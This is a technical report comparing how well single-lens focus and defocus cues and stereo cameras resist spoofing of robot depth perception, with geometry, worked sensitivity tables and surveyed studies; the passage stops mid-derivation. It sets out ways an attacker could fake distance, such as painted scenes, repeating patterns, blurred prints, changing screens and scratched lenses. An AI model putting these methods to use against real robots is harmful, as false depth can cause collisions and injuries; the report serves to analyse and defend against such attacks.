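# Spoofing Robot Depth Perception: Single-Sensor Cues Compared with Stereo Cameras

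## What depth perception is and what it means to spoof it

In robotics, depth perception means estimating distance from sensor data. It usually produces a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds the estimated distance to the surface seen there. A robot's software uses that map to set a driving speed, place a foot or extend an arm. With an ordinary camera, software has to infer distance from cues in the images because the camera doesn't measure it directly. An adversary who understands one of these cues can sometimes fake it.

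Engineers can estimate distance using one sensor behind one lens, or using two cameras mounted some way apart, called stereo. The optical cues available through one lens resist deception better than stereo only under some conditions. Blur and focus depend on where the light comes from, so a photograph of a distant street, held one metre from the lens, still comes into focus at one metre. Stereo offers the same protection, since two cameras also place the photograph at one metre. A lens cue may do better where a repeating pattern leads stereo software to pair up the wrong points, but it loses accuracy sooner as distance grows, because a lens is usually much narrower than the gap between two cameras. Neither method is safe from someone who can shine light into the cameras or tamper with the glass. Software that estimates distance from a single ordinary picture also needs only one lens, but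 it lacks the protection that blur and focus provide.

### Why one picture does not fix distance

In the simplest model of a camera, light passes through a pinhole and lands on a flat sensor. An object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height h = fH/Z, where f is the distance from the pinhole to the sensor. Doubling both H and Z leaves h unchanged. A car 1.5 metres tall at 20 metres and a 15-centimetre toy at 2 metres therefore make images of the same height. Light from every point along a given ray lands on the same spot of the sensor, so the picture records the direction of the light but not the distance it travelled. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a study of deliberately damaged camera optics, calls depth estimation "fundamentally underconstrained" for this reason. Choosing among the possible distances requires further evidence.

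A monocular depth network is a neural network that estimates depth from one ordinary picture, using regularities learned in training. According to He and colleagues, such networks rely on cues like object boundaries, shading, highlights, silhouettes and the place where an object meets the ground. The learned regularities hold in most scenes, but the laws of optics don't guarantee them, and an attacker can arrange a scene in which they fail. The network also receives pixel values with no record of their origin, so it uses a bright streak made by a damaged lens as evidence about the scene.

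A lens provides evidence of depth that a pinhole does not. It gathers light across its whole width and brings a point to a sharp spot only if the point lies at the distance of focus. Light from nearer or farther points spreads into a larger spot, called the blur kernel. Depth from focus estimates distance by sweeping the focus and finding the setting at which each point is sharpest. Depth from defocus uses the amount of blur, usually by comparing two images with different focus or aperture, because a soft-looking patch in a single image could be an out-of-focus brick wall or a sharply focused cloud.

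With a plain round aperture, the blur kernel is roughly a disc that changes size with distance but hardly changes shape. A coded aperture is a patterned mask or optical element in the lens that gives the blur a more distinctive shape, so software can estimate distance from it more easily.

Dual-pixel sensors get the same information another way. Each pixel has two halves that receive light through different sides of the lens, so an out-of-focus point appears in slightly different places in the two half-images. A light-field camera extends this by recording the direction of incoming light as well as its brightness, again through one lens.

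A stereo system views a scene from two cameras, so the same point appears in different positions in the two images. This shift, called disparity, is larger for near objects than for far ones. The distance between the viewpoints is called the baseline. A single lens has a baseline too, the width of its aperture, but stereo's is wider. To measure disparity, software must first find the same point in both images, and this matching step is the most obvious target for spoofing stereo.

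All these methods can work with whatever light the scene provides. The main alternatives are lidar, time-of-flight cameras and structured-light cameras, which emit their own light. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), describe lidar as precise about depth but note that, because it relies on detecting its own returning laser pulses, it will also accept pulses that an attacker sends.

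### Spoofing, jamming and accident

In this report, spoofing means deliberately making a sensor or its software report a false distance. Security researchers distinguish it from jamming. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines spoofing as the use of false but physically plausible signals, and jamming as interference that degrades or disables the sensor. These definitions come from a discussion of satellite navigation, motion sensors, ultrasound and radar, but they also apply to cameras. The difference matters to a robot's designer because a robot may be able to detect that its camera has been blinded and stop, whereas a spoofed camera produces a depth map that looks normal but contains false distances.

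The literature disagrees about how broadly to define spoofing. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey about sensor hardware, uses the term when a sensor produces measurements that look legitimate but are wrong. It excludes physical adversarial examples, which are objects or patterns designed to make a vision model err, because they do not exploit a flaw in the sensor. By this definition, a printed pattern on the back of a van is not spoofing, because the camera records the pattern accurately and the error arises later, in the network. A broader definition that includes such patterns is more useful for a question about distance, since the robot brakes at the wrong moment in both cases.

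The same errors can happen by accident. Fog scatters light and reduces contrast, glare saturates part of the image, and a glass door may show the camera the room behind it or a reflection of the room in front. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies exclusively on cameras to see, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation summary from the US road-safety regulator. The agency lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and says the system failed to detect glare and airborne obscurants, or to warn the driver in time. Tesla's analysis found that an updated detector of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine. The agency was still requesting data in July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Nobody attacked these cars, and the investigation concerns missed hazards and late warnings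 more than errors in a depth map, but it shows what can happen when a camera's view degrades and the software does not detect the problem.

Spoofing differs from accidental error because it is intentional. A depth error on one frame in ten thousand might be tolerable if weather causes it, but it is much less tolerable if an attacker can choose the frame. Average accuracy in fog is therefore a poor measure of resistance to an attacker, who looks for the worst case and can repeat it once found. However, it is not always possible to distinguish an attack from an accident by the physical evidence. He et al. chose to attack with a scratch partly because it passes for ordinary wear.

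### Where the attacker acts, what they know and what they want

An attacker who has broken into a robot's computer can rewrite the image pixel by pixel, and no choice of lens will help much. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call this the digital setting and contrast it with the physical setting, in which the attacker controls only the robot's surroundings. This report compares single-lens cues with stereo in the physical setting, but also allows that the attacker may reach the outside of the camera.

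An attacker can change the scene with a poster, a painted surface or an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern optimised to make a vision model err when it appears in view. They can also add light with a projector, a laser or a lamp aimed at the camera, or alter the lens with a sticker, an extra optical element or a scratch. He and colleagues describe how these methods differ in practice. A pattern in the scene stays in one place and affects any vehicle whose camera passes it. Projected light usually requires the attacker or their equipment to be active when the camera captures the image. A change to the lens travels with one vehicle. The attacker needs unattended access to make it, for example while the vehicle is in a car park, but does not have to stay afterwards.

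Where a spoof acts also matters when comparing cues. Blur and disparity can both register the position of a poster because it occupies a real place in space. Light that enters the lens at an angle and scatters inside it has no such position, so there is no reason to expect its blur to match any distance in the scene.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the internal parameters of its neural network. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals and either works from inputs and outputs or hopes that an attack designed on a similar system will transfer. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, but the term is used loosely. Khan and colleagues use it for partial knowledge, such as knowing the network's design but not its parameters, while Guesmi and colleagues use it for attacks that transfer from one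 model to another. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, which is the hardest test of a robustness claim.

These categories come from research on neural networks, and they fit optical cues imperfectly. An attacker targeting depth from focus may care more about the camera's focal length, aperture and focus setting, which are often easy to find out, than about network parameters. The attacker in He and colleagues' study has approximate knowledge of the camera, obtainable from the manufacturer's specifications, and tests designs on a substitute network without access to the victim's software. Attackers generally seem to need less knowledge to fool cameras than other sensors. Across 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles, Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly targeted cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar tended to assume full knowledge.

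As for aims, an attacker can try to move an object nearer, move it farther away, make it vanish or invent one that is not there. Khan and colleagues define hiding and appearance attacks in terms of traffic signs, but both have a plain meaning in a depth map. An object vanishes when its pixels take on the distance of whatever lies behind it. An invented object is a patch of empty space whose pixels report something close. The harm differs with the aim:

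- **Nearer.** A self-driving car brakes hard for a vehicle that is still far ahead, and the driver behind runs into it.
- **Farther.** A drone approaching a wall starts to slow down too late and hits it.
- **Vanished.** A humanoid carrying a crate treads on a toolbox that its depth map has merged with the floor.
- **Invented.** A hospital delivery robot halts in an empty corridor, and the medicine does not arrive.

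*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of attacks on robots, lists collisions with obstacles and failure to reach the destination as consequences of sensor spoofing. The severity of the consequences depends heavily on the size of the error. In He and colleagues' tests on recorded driving scenes, scratches made vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. For a car 20 metres ahead, those extremes would mean estimates of 13.6 and 27.2 metres. The study did not test how a vehicle would respond to the wrong estimate, and a planner that averages over many frames or consults another sensor might offset part of the error.

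### What present robots carry

Companies developing automated driving disagree about whether cameras are enough. Tesla began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also scans its surroundings with lasers. Khan and colleagues treat camera, lidar and radar together as relatively standard for autonomous road vehicles. They describe drones and other robots as more varied and sometimes simpler, with some relying heavily on satellite positioning and motion sensors, or purely on optical flow, the apparent movement of the image as the machine moves. Optical flow can steady a drone over the ground, but without a known speed or height it does not give distances in metres.

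In *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots*, Chen (2026) presents the options for wheeled mobile robots as 3D lidar, a depth camera or both. Chen is an executive at Orbbec, which sells such sensors. The German engineering site ingenieur.de takes a similar view in *Kamera, Lidar oder Radar* (2026), which discusses why robots mostly need several "eyes".

Humanoid robots sense depth in different ways. 1X specifies a pair of 8.85-megapixel stereo fisheye cameras for its household robot NEO, and Unitree's H2 has a binocular camera, as Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported at its launch. Other Unitree models add active sensing. Unitree lists 3D lidar and a depth camera for the H1, and Weston Robot's *G1* (2025) lists a Livox lidar and an Intel RealSense D435i for the smaller G1. The D435i is both a stereo camera and an active sensor, because it projects an infrared pattern that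 lets it match points on blank walls. LimX Dynamics' humanoids use RealSense depth mapping to climb stairs and avoid people, according to Chip.pl's *Technologia 3D i NVIDIA rewolucjonizują nawigację robotów* (2026). Suppliers are also combining sensors in single modules. One from STMicroelectronics and Leopard Imaging contains a camera, a motion sensor and a time-of-flight unit that measures about 2,300 points at up to 100 frames a second, according to ETN's *Yksi moduuli korvaa robottien erilliset kamera-, LiDAR- ja liikeanturit*.

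It is unclear how many robots use depth from focus or coded apertures, and parts lists are not enough to tell. A camera with a motorised lens could provide a focus cue without any separate component, and a maker may describe its cameras in detail without saying how the software gets distance from them. Some published designs make blur less useful as a cue. Figure advertises an expanded depth of field for the cameras of its Figure 03 humanoid, which keeps more of the scene sharp at once. Fisheye lenses like those on NEO tend to have the same effect because their focal length is short. Sharpness at every distance helps a robot recognise and grasp objects, but it leaves very little blur for measuring how far away they are.

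## The geometry shared by blur and stereo

Depth from defocus and stereo share the same geometry, although engineers have usually treated them as rival principles. A wide lens blurs an out-of-focus point more than a narrow one does, just as two cameras mounted far apart record a larger disparity than two mounted close together. Schechner and Kiryati (2000) showed in *Depth from Defocus vs. Stereo* that a lens of width D spreads a point of light into a blur kernel whose diameter equals the disparity that two cameras with baseline D would record for that point. The usual finding that blur is the weaker depth cue is therefore mainly due to the small size of lenses.

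### From one lens to two pinholes

A lens of width D, with a sensor at distance v behind it, is focused on points at distance u0. Schechner and Kiryati cover all of the lens except two pinholes at opposite ends of a diameter, so only two narrow rays from each point in the scene reach the sensor.

If the point lies straight ahead at distance u0, the two rays meet at one spot on the sensor, because that is what it means for the point to be in focus. Now bring the point nearer, to distance u. The ray to the upper pinhole has to climb D/2 over the shorter distance, so its slope increases by (D/2)·(1/u − 1/u0). For small angles, a thin lens bends every ray through a given place on the glass by the same amount, so the ray leaves the lens with the same extra slope. Over the distance v, that extra slope moves its landing point by (D/2)·v·(1/u − 1/u0). The ray through the lower pinhole lands equally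 far off on the other side. The sensor therefore records two dots, and the distance between them is

d = D·v·|1/u − 1/u0|

Uncovering the rest of the lens fills in a disc with the two dots at opposite ends of a diameter, so d is also the diameter of the blur kernel.

Two pinhole cameras a distance D apart can replace the lens. Each has its sensor at distance v behind the pinhole, and both are turned inward until a point at u0 falls in the centre of both images. When the point moves to u, the angle at which each camera sees it changes by (D/2)·(1/u − 1/u0), in opposite directions for the two cameras, and the two images shift apart by the same d as before. Most robot stereo cameras point straight ahead, so u0 is at infinity and the formula becomes d = D·v/u, the standard relation between depth and disparity in textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

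The blur formula also holds for human eyes. *Monovision-induced motion illusions in presbyopic and non-presbyopic populations* gives the blur angle as the pupil width multiplied by the focus error in dioptres (inverse metres). A 3 mm pupil with a one-dioptre error produces a blur of about 10 arcminutes, a third of the width of the full moon.

Unlike disparity, the blur from a plain round lens doesn't show whether a point is nearer or farther than the distance of focus. When a point passes through that distance, the two stereo images swap sides, so the disparity changes sign. The blur kernel only shrinks and grows again, so a point slightly too near can produce the same disc as one slightly too far. *DfD-GS* (Ueda, Yagawa and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs a scene from one sharp and one blurred photograph, avoids this ambiguity by focusing on the nearest surface, so that everything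 else lies beyond it. Taking two pictures at different focus settings also resolves it.

### How much distance one pixel covers

A robot needs to know how much d changes when the distance changes a little. Differentiating the formula gives a rate of D·v/u². If the sensor's pixels have width p, a change of one pixel in blur or disparity corresponds to a depth change of about

Δu ≈ u²·p/(D·v)

The focus distance u0 has dropped out. It determines where the blur is zero, but not how fast the blur changes with distance.

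Suppose v is 8 mm and p is 3 µm, which are plausible values for a robot's camera. Let the lens have an aperture of 5 mm and the stereo pair a baseline of 120 mm, the same as the ZED X. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026) compares seven commercial stereo cameras, including the ZED X, with baselines from 7.5 to 100 cm. At 5 m, one pixel corresponds to about 1.9 m of depth for the lens and 0.08 m for the stereo pair. The ratio is 24, which is 120 divided by 5, so two cameras 5 mm apart would be no more sensitive than the lens.

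Sensitivity falls with the square of distance for both blur and stereo, so neither overtakes the other as the object moves away. Schechner and Kiryati's *Depth from Defocus vs. Stereo* (1998) puts typical apertures at around 1 cm and stereo baselines at ten to a hundred times that.

A wider lens cannot easily close the gap. A 5 mm aperture at a focal length of 8 mm is already f/1.6, a fast lens, and lenses much wider than their focal length are rare. A longer focal length allows a wider aperture and magnifies the blur, but it narrows the view. Ueda and colleagues photographed real scenes at 70 mm and f/4, an aperture of 17.5 mm. They calculate that, with the pictures shrunk from 4,672 pixels across to 256, a one-pixel change in blur radius at 0.3 m corresponds to about 1.4 cm of depth. At the original resolution, the same formula gives less than a millimetre.

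### A wall painted as an open road

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall painted with a road running to the horizon. The cue that exposes the painting is the difference between the wall's blur or disparity and that of a real horizon. With the horizon at infinity, the difference is D·v/u, or D·v/(u·p) in pixels. The table lists this difference for the same two cameras, and the depth change that one pixel represents.

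| Distance to wall | Blur cue, 5 mm lens | Disparity cue, 120 mm baseline | Depth per pixel, lens | Depth per pixel, stereo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6.7 pixels | 160 pixels | 0.3 m | 0.01 m |
| 5 m | 2.7 pixels | 64 pixels | 1.9 m | 0.08 m |
| 10 m | 1.3 pixels | 32 pixels | 7.5 m | 0.3 m |
| 30 m | 0.4 pixels | 11 pixels | 68 m | 2.8 m |

At 10 m the stereo cue is large, while the blur cue is just over a pixel. At 30 m, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in about two seconds, the stereo cue is still 11 pixels, but the blur cue is less than half a pixel. The 68 m in the last row comes from applying the small-change formula beyond its valid range. No object beyond 30 m, however distant, would differ from the wall by a whole pixel of blur.

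The cue is weaker for the parts of the painting that represent nearer places. If the wall stands at 10 m, painted road meant to look 20 m away differs from real road at that distance by 0.7 pixels of blur and 16 pixels of disparity. Painted road meant to look 11 m away differs by 0.1 pixels of blur and 3 pixels of disparity. The weaker cue matters less to the robot in this case because the painted distance is close to the wall's actual distance.

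The focus setting can also make the wall's blur match that of a real horizon. A lens focused at 20 m gives both the wall at 10 m and the horizon a blur kernel 0.7 pixels wide, because they are equally far from focus in diopters, on opposite sides. Software that measured only the size of the blur in one picture could not tell them apart.

A bigger lens would produce much more blur. At full resolution, the 70 mm lens that Ueda and colleagues used would blur the wall at 10 m by about 24 pixels, nearly as many as the 120 mm stereo pair gives. However, the view in their square pictures is only about 19 degrees wide. A stereo pair with the same lenses would also benefit from the longer focal length.

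### Measuring less than a pixel

Stereo software can measure shifts smaller than one pixel by scoring the match at several whole-pixel shifts, fitting a curve through the scores and taking its peak, which usually falls between pixels. How well this works depends on how much of the image contributes to the estimate.

*Stereoscopic Methods for High-Performance Object Detection and Distance Estimation*, a doctoral thesis (Pinggera, 2018), tested stereo algorithms on vehicles 50 to 160 m ahead, using a long-range radar as the reference. The best methods combined many separate estimates from one vehicle into a single disparity, and the spread of their errors was below a tenth of a pixel. This spread excludes any constant offset by design. Some methods also gave estimates biased towards whole-pixel values, an error known as pixel locking, but suitable corrections removed most of it.

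Jiang and colleagues, of the stereo company NODAR, found larger errors when they compared individual points across an outdoor scene. Their measurements fitted a disparity error of about 0.31 pixels at full resolution, and the depth error at 39 m was 2.6 m. Their main reference was a slower stereo algorithm from the same company, run on the same images, so an error common to both algorithms would not show up. A separate check with a flat textured board agreed well but covered distances only up to 9 m.

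In the painted-wall example, an error of 0.3 pixels at 30 m would misplace the wall by about 0.8 m, so stereo would still expose the painting easily. At much longer range, stereo disparity also shrinks to a few pixels. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a truck with a 30 cm baseline and a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A vehicle 200 m away has a disparity of only 3 pixels, and one pixel corresponds to about 67 m of depth. The proposed remedy is again to pool hundreds of pixels from the same vehicle.

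Stereo precision also depends on keeping the two cameras aligned. In the worked example, a relative twist of 0.02 degrees shifts the disparity by one pixel. Pinggera found that an error in the cameras' inward angle adds a constant offset to disparity, while an error in relative pitch makes the estimates more scattered. Longer baselines make alignment harder to maintain. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a 1 m mount is 100 times as sensitive to shocks and vibration as a 10 cm one, and they recorded frame-to-frame changes in alignment between two cameras 1.2 m apart on a car.

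Sub-pixel blur is harder to use than a sub-pixel stereo shift because it lowers contrast instead of moving detail. The loss is greatest in the finest detail. If light spreads evenly over the blur disc, the 1.3-pixel blur of the wall at 10 m removes about 46% of the contrast from the finest stripes the sensor can record, and the 0.4-pixel blur at 30 m removes about 6%. For small amounts of blur, the loss grows with the square of the blur diameter, so halving the diameter leaves a quarter of the signal, whereas halving a stereo shift leaves half.

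A 6% loss is measurable in principle, but slightly soft paint could also cause it. Changing the focus makes the difference much larger. With the example lens focused at about 13 m, a real horizon would lose 28% of its finest contrast and the wall at 30 m only 9%, although the software still needs a second picture. Schechner and Kiryati (1999), in *The Optimal Axial Interval in Estimating Depth from Defocus*, recommend a change of focus large enough to alter the blur diameter by at least one pixel but less than two. Smaller changes make poor use of even the finest detail, and larger ones make the estimates from some detail unstable.

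### Repeating patterns

The equivalence holds only if software can measure d correctly, which it may not be able to do on a regular pattern. For example, suppose a fence with vertical slats every 10 cm stands 5 m from the example stereo camera. The slats repeat every 53 pixels in each image, and the true disparity is 64 pixels. Shifts of 11 and 117 pixels would line up the slats just as well, but they correspond to distances of 30 m and 2.7 m. Software can identify the correct shift only from something irregular, such as the end of the fence or a broken slat.

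Schechner and Kiryati express the limit in terms of νd, the number of repeats by which the pattern shifts between the two images. Here ν is the pattern's spatial frequency in repeats per pixel, and d is the shift in pixels. If the shift could go either way, the match is unique only while νd is below 1/2. If the direction is known, as it is when the cameras point straight ahead, the match is unique over a range of one whole repeat.

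With such cameras, and a pattern facing them squarely, νd equals the baseline divided by the spacing of the pattern. Distance cancels out because the disparity and the image of the pattern shrink equally as distance grows. Any regular upright pattern with a spacing under 120 mm, including one printed by an attacker, can therefore confuse a stereo pair with a 120 mm baseline at every distance where the cameras can resolve the pattern.

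Defocus has a similar problem, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. As the blur kernel grows, the contrast of a striped pattern falls, reaching zero when νd is 1.22. Beyond that point the stripes reappear with light and dark reversed, and their contrast peaks at about 1.63 before weakening. Software can calculate the blur diameter from the contrast only up to 1.63, because beyond that several diameters can produce the same contrast. Schechner and Kiryati found a slightly lower limit, 1.46, for stable estimates from two focus settings, and they note that Watanabe and Nayar got the same figure in tests of their own algorithm.

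The limits of 1.63 for blur and 1/2 for stereo count detail in different directions. Defocus spreads light in every direction, so all fine detail counts towards its limit. Disparity shifts the image only along the baseline, so only repetition in that direction counts. For stripes 6 cm apart, tilted 10 degrees from horizontal, an imaginary lens 120 mm wide and focused far away would give a νd of 2, which is past the limit for blur. For a stereo pair with the same baseline, the relevant value is about 0.35, and the match is unique. Stereo can therefore still use fine detail that runs mostly across its baseline, but noise causes errors about six times as large as it would with upright stripes. Exactly horizontal stripes provide no disparity at all.

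With real lenses, size matters more than either limit. A 5 mm lens focused far away gives ambiguous depth only on patterns with a spacing below about 3 mm, which the example sensor cannot resolve beyond about 4 m. The fence causes no ambiguity for this lens or for two cameras 5 mm apart, but both have the same poor depth sensitivity.

The figure of 1.63 also depends on the assumption that light spreads evenly over the blur disc. If the disc instead fades smoothly towards its edge like a Gaussian bell curve, the contrast never reverses and each blur diameter gives a different contrast. Saadat (2026), in *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices*, argues from diffraction theory that real cameras come close to this for focus distances of 1 to 100 m. The paper contains no experiments and considers only objects within 10% of the focus distance. A wall at 10 m standing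 in for a horizon is far outside that range. Schechner and Kiryati add that a Gaussian kernel would remove the ambiguity but leave so little contrast in the finest detail that small amounts of noise would cause very large errors.

Depth from focus avoids the problem because it requires only finding the focus setting with the highest contrast, not calculating a blur diameter from a contrast value. Every stripe pattern has its highest contrast in focus, and the reversed stripes that appear at greater blur have much lower contrast, so the peak is unique. The equivalent procedure in stereo, turning the cameras slowly inward until the images match, would produce several perfect matches on a fence.

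Schechner and Kiryati attach two conditions to this. The software must measure sharpness over a patch wider than the largest blur kernel, and the surface within that patch must be at roughly one distance. Otherwise, light from a nearby edge can spread into the patch and make the search return a wrong result. In their example, the brightness at a point five pixels from an edge changes most steeply when the blur radius is five pixels rather than zero.

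Most natural surfaces contain both coarse and fine detail. Stereo and defocus can both use the coarse detail to estimate a rough distance, then choose among the candidate distances that the fine detail allows. A clean repeating pattern is useful to an attacker because it lacks the coarse detail needed to narrow down those candidates.

### Partly hidden surfaces

When a near object covers part of a far one, some points on the far object are visible from only one end of the baseline. With a foreground edge at 2 m and a background at 10 m, the affected strip is 128 pixels wide for the example stereo pair and about 5 for the lens. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats this lost visibility as a drawback of longer baselines.

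Occlusion would affect a lens more often than a stereo pair of equal size, because stereo needs only two clear rays from each point, while a nearer object can block any part of the much wider bundle of rays that fills a lens. But the consequences are milder for the lens. It still yields a distance, with some error, when it loses a small part of the bundle, whereas stereo has nothing to match if either ray is blocked. If the nearer object covers more than half of the lens, a focus sweep can find two sharp settings for the same pixel, one for each surface.

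### What size does not explain

Because the stereo pair's advantage in sensitivity comes from its width, Schechner and Kiryati argue that researchers should scale results by equipment size before comparing methods. The differences that remain after scaling come from the methods themselves.

Blur responds to detail at any angle because a lens has width in two dimensions. A stereo baseline extends in only one, so a pair of cameras mounted side by side can't use horizontal lines to measure depth. A lens also collects rays across its whole area, which gives the software more evidence than two rays do. Farid and Simoncelli tested this by using one optical system for both blur and stereo, with the stereo baseline equal to the width of the lens. Schechner and Kiryati report that the depth estimates fluctuated considerably less with blur than with stereo.

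Part of the theoretical advantage, however, comes from an idealisation. Schechner and Kiryati compare a full lens with two pinholes, which admit very little light. Each camera in a real stereo pair has its own lens, so a single-lens camera does not have the same brightness advantage over the pair.

Not every way of using a single lens benefits, either. *Revisiting Disparity from Dual-Pixel Images* (2024) reports a simulation in which the same matching method measured disparity on a chart of random dots, using stereo images and then the two half-images of a dual-pixel sensor. The method was accurate for most pixels in the stereo images but made many errors with the dual-pixel images, which have a small shift and a large blur that differs in shape between the two halves.

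Schechner and Kiryati conclude that defocus is preferable to small-baseline stereo when a lens provides enough resolution for the task. They also conclude that stereo will remain the cheaper way to get more resolution as long as moving two cameras apart costs less than building a wider lens. The resolution needed depends mostly on distance. If someone holds a screen half a metre from the example camera and displays a scene that should be 2 m away, the discrepancy is 20 pixels of blur or 480 pixels of disparity, and either is more than enough to reveal the screen.

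## Depth from focus, defocus and coded apertures

A lens blurs a nearby screen by a predictable amount, but the picture on the screen may already be soft, like a photograph of a misty hillside. Blur is a reliable guide to distance only if the software can tell these two kinds of softness apart. It can do so on any surface with enough fine detail if it compares several focus settings or several parts of one lens, but not if it measures blur in a single ordinary exposure. A coded aperture falls somewhere in between.

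### Sweeping the focus

For depth from focus, a camera takes a series of pictures called a focal stack, moving the lens or sensor slightly between exposures so that each picture is sharp at a different distance. Refocusing an 8 mm lens from infinity to 5 m moves the sensor about 13 µm, based on a relation given by Schechner and Kiryati.

For each pixel, software then calculates a sharpness score for a small surrounding patch in every picture in the stack and picks the picture with the highest score. The focus setting of that picture gives the object's distance u through the lens equation, 1/u = 1/F − 1/v, where F is the focal length and v is the distance from lens to sensor.

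*A second-order theory of texture for depth from focus* (Ranganathan and Gkioulekas, 2026) analyses a simple focus score, the variance of brightness within an image patch divided by the square of the mean brightness. Blur averages neighbouring points, so the variance is highest when the patch is in focus. For their experiments, Ranganathan and Gkioulekas switched to a filter that responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because it performed better.

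They also derive how much texture the search needs. Let x be the variance due to texture divided by the variance due to sensor noise, and let T be the number of pixels in the patch. The chance that a completely blurred picture scores higher than the sharp one is below 5% if

x/√(1 + (x + 1)²) · √((T − 1)/2) > 1.64

A patch of 5 by 5 pixels therefore needs texture slightly stronger than the noise, with x at about 1.1. For a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, an x of 0.36 is enough, but the larger patch loses small details of the depth map and mixes distances at the edges of objects.

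Recent methods replace the fixed score with a neural network. *DualFocus* (2025) extracts features from each photograph, orders them by focus distance and computes how they change from one distance to the next. It also pushes the network towards a single focus peak for each pixel. *Towards Minimal Focal Stack in Shape from Focus* (2026) reduces the number of photographs needed. It estimates an image that is sharp everywhere and uses the difference between that image and each photograph as an extra focus cue.

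None of these papers tests spoofing, so the effects described here are deduced from the optics. Blurring a picture before printing it lowers its sharpness score at every focus setting, but the score still peaks at the distance of the paper. With enough printed blur, the peak becomes indistinguishable from noise and the software returns a random distance or none, so a forger can ruin the measurement this way but can't choose the distance.

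The forger could move the peak by using a mirror or an extra lens to make light arrive as if from another distance. A screen that changes during the sweep could also move it, by showing a soft picture most of the time and a crisp one when the camera focuses at the false distance. The camera's own blur limits the screen method. The example lens from the geometry above has a 5 mm aperture and sits 8 mm from a sensor with 3 µm pixels. When it focuses at 3 m, it blurs a screen at 1 m by about 9 pixels, so only coarse patterns on the screen would keep any contrast.

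A static print can spoof depth only through the edge leakage described earlier. Bold outlines around blank areas could create false peaks near the outlines, unless the software uses a patch wider than the largest blur kernel.

### Comparing two blurred pictures

Depth from defocus measures how blurred a point is instead of searching for the focus setting that makes it sharp, so two pictures can be enough. *What is a Good Model for Depth from Defocus?* compares three ways of using them: finding the extra blur that turns one picture into the other, blurring both until they match, and deblurring both until they match. Each candidate distance corresponds to a pair of blur kernels, and the distance whose kernels produce the best match is the estimate. Blurring both pictures usually worked well, although it removes detail. Deblurring depended heavily on the shape of the kernel and was better suited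 to coded apertures.

*Depth from Defocus via Direct Optimization* (Jackson, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a more thorough search that solves for both the sharp scene and its depth. The program first stitches together the sharpest parts of a focal stack, then blurs the result as the camera would at each of 100 candidate distances. For every pixel, it keeps the distance that best reproduces the photographs and refines it with a finer search. It then holds the depth map fixed while it recalculates the sharp image, and alternates between estimating depth and recalculating the image for a set number of rounds.

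On NYUv2, a standard collection of indoor photographs with measured depths, the root-mean-square error was 0.109 m, compared with 0.232 m for the best earlier method in the comparison, a network trained on measured depths. The researchers generated artificial blur for this test with the same formula that their program then inverted, so the test did not include the flaws of a real lens. They also ran the program on real focal stacks from a phone, but they had no measured depths for these and could judge the results only by eye.

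A much cheaper calculation uses very small changes in blur. Luo, Mamish and colleagues (2025), in *Focal Split*, built a handheld camera modelled on the eyes of jumping spiders, which have layered retinas that receive the same scene at slightly different focus. A beam splitter behind a single lens sends the light to two sensors at different distances from the lens, so both pictures come from the same instant. After the software has resized the pictures to match, it calculates depth as

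Z = a/(b + Iₛ/∇²I)

Here a and b are constants of the camera, Iₛ is the difference in brightness between the two pictures at a pixel, and ∇²I, the Laplacian, measures how far that pixel's brightness departs from the average of its neighbours. The formula works because a little extra Gaussian blur darkens bright ridges and brightens dark troughs, changing each pixel in proportion to ∇²I. The constant of proportionality depends on how wide the blur already is, so dividing Iₛ by ∇²I gives the blur width, and from that the distance. The calculation takes about 500 arithmetic operations per pixel.

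The prototype measures distances from 0.4 to 1.2 m and produces 2.1 depth maps a second on 4.9 W. A successor, *SpiderCam* (Ferreira, Li and colleagues, 2026), produces 32.5 maps a second on 0.62 W, with error under 10% between 0.45 and 0.97 m. It combines six estimates for each pixel because its low-power sensors are noisy. When the Focal Split formula was applied to the same pictures, error stayed within 10% only between 0.60 and 0.83 m. *SpiderCam* also compares low-power stereo systems. Those that reported total power used 2 to 2.8 W, but none reported a working range measured on real scenes, so the comparison is little help in judging which cue gives better depth for the same power.

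In dim light, noise can hide the difference between two differently focused pictures. *Blurry-Edges* (Xu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of colours and edges to each noisy patch, then calculates depth from how blurred the same edge is in each picture. This method uses the pixels along an edge together, but it does not measure depth directly in areas without edges.

### Blur in the print and blur from the lens

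Some methods estimate depth from the blur in one ordinary picture. *Dark Channel-Assisted Depth-from-Defocus from a Single Image* (2025) uses photographs to which the researchers added blur simulating a 9 mm f/2 lens focused at 0.7 m. *Camera-Independent Single Image Depth Estimation from Defocus Blur* (2023) points out that one picture can't show whether a blurred object is in front of the plane of focus or behind it.

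A deliberately blurred print creates a further ambiguity. Neither paper tests one, but the size of the effect follows from how blurs combine. If a lens blurs an already soft picture, the squares of the two widths add. Suppose that the lens has width D and is focused at infinity, and that the forger softens the picture by a width w, measured on the paper. At distance u, the lens contributes a blur of D·v/u on the sensor and the print contributes w·v/u. Software that attributes all the blur to the lens will calculate a distance of

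u·D/√(D² + w²)

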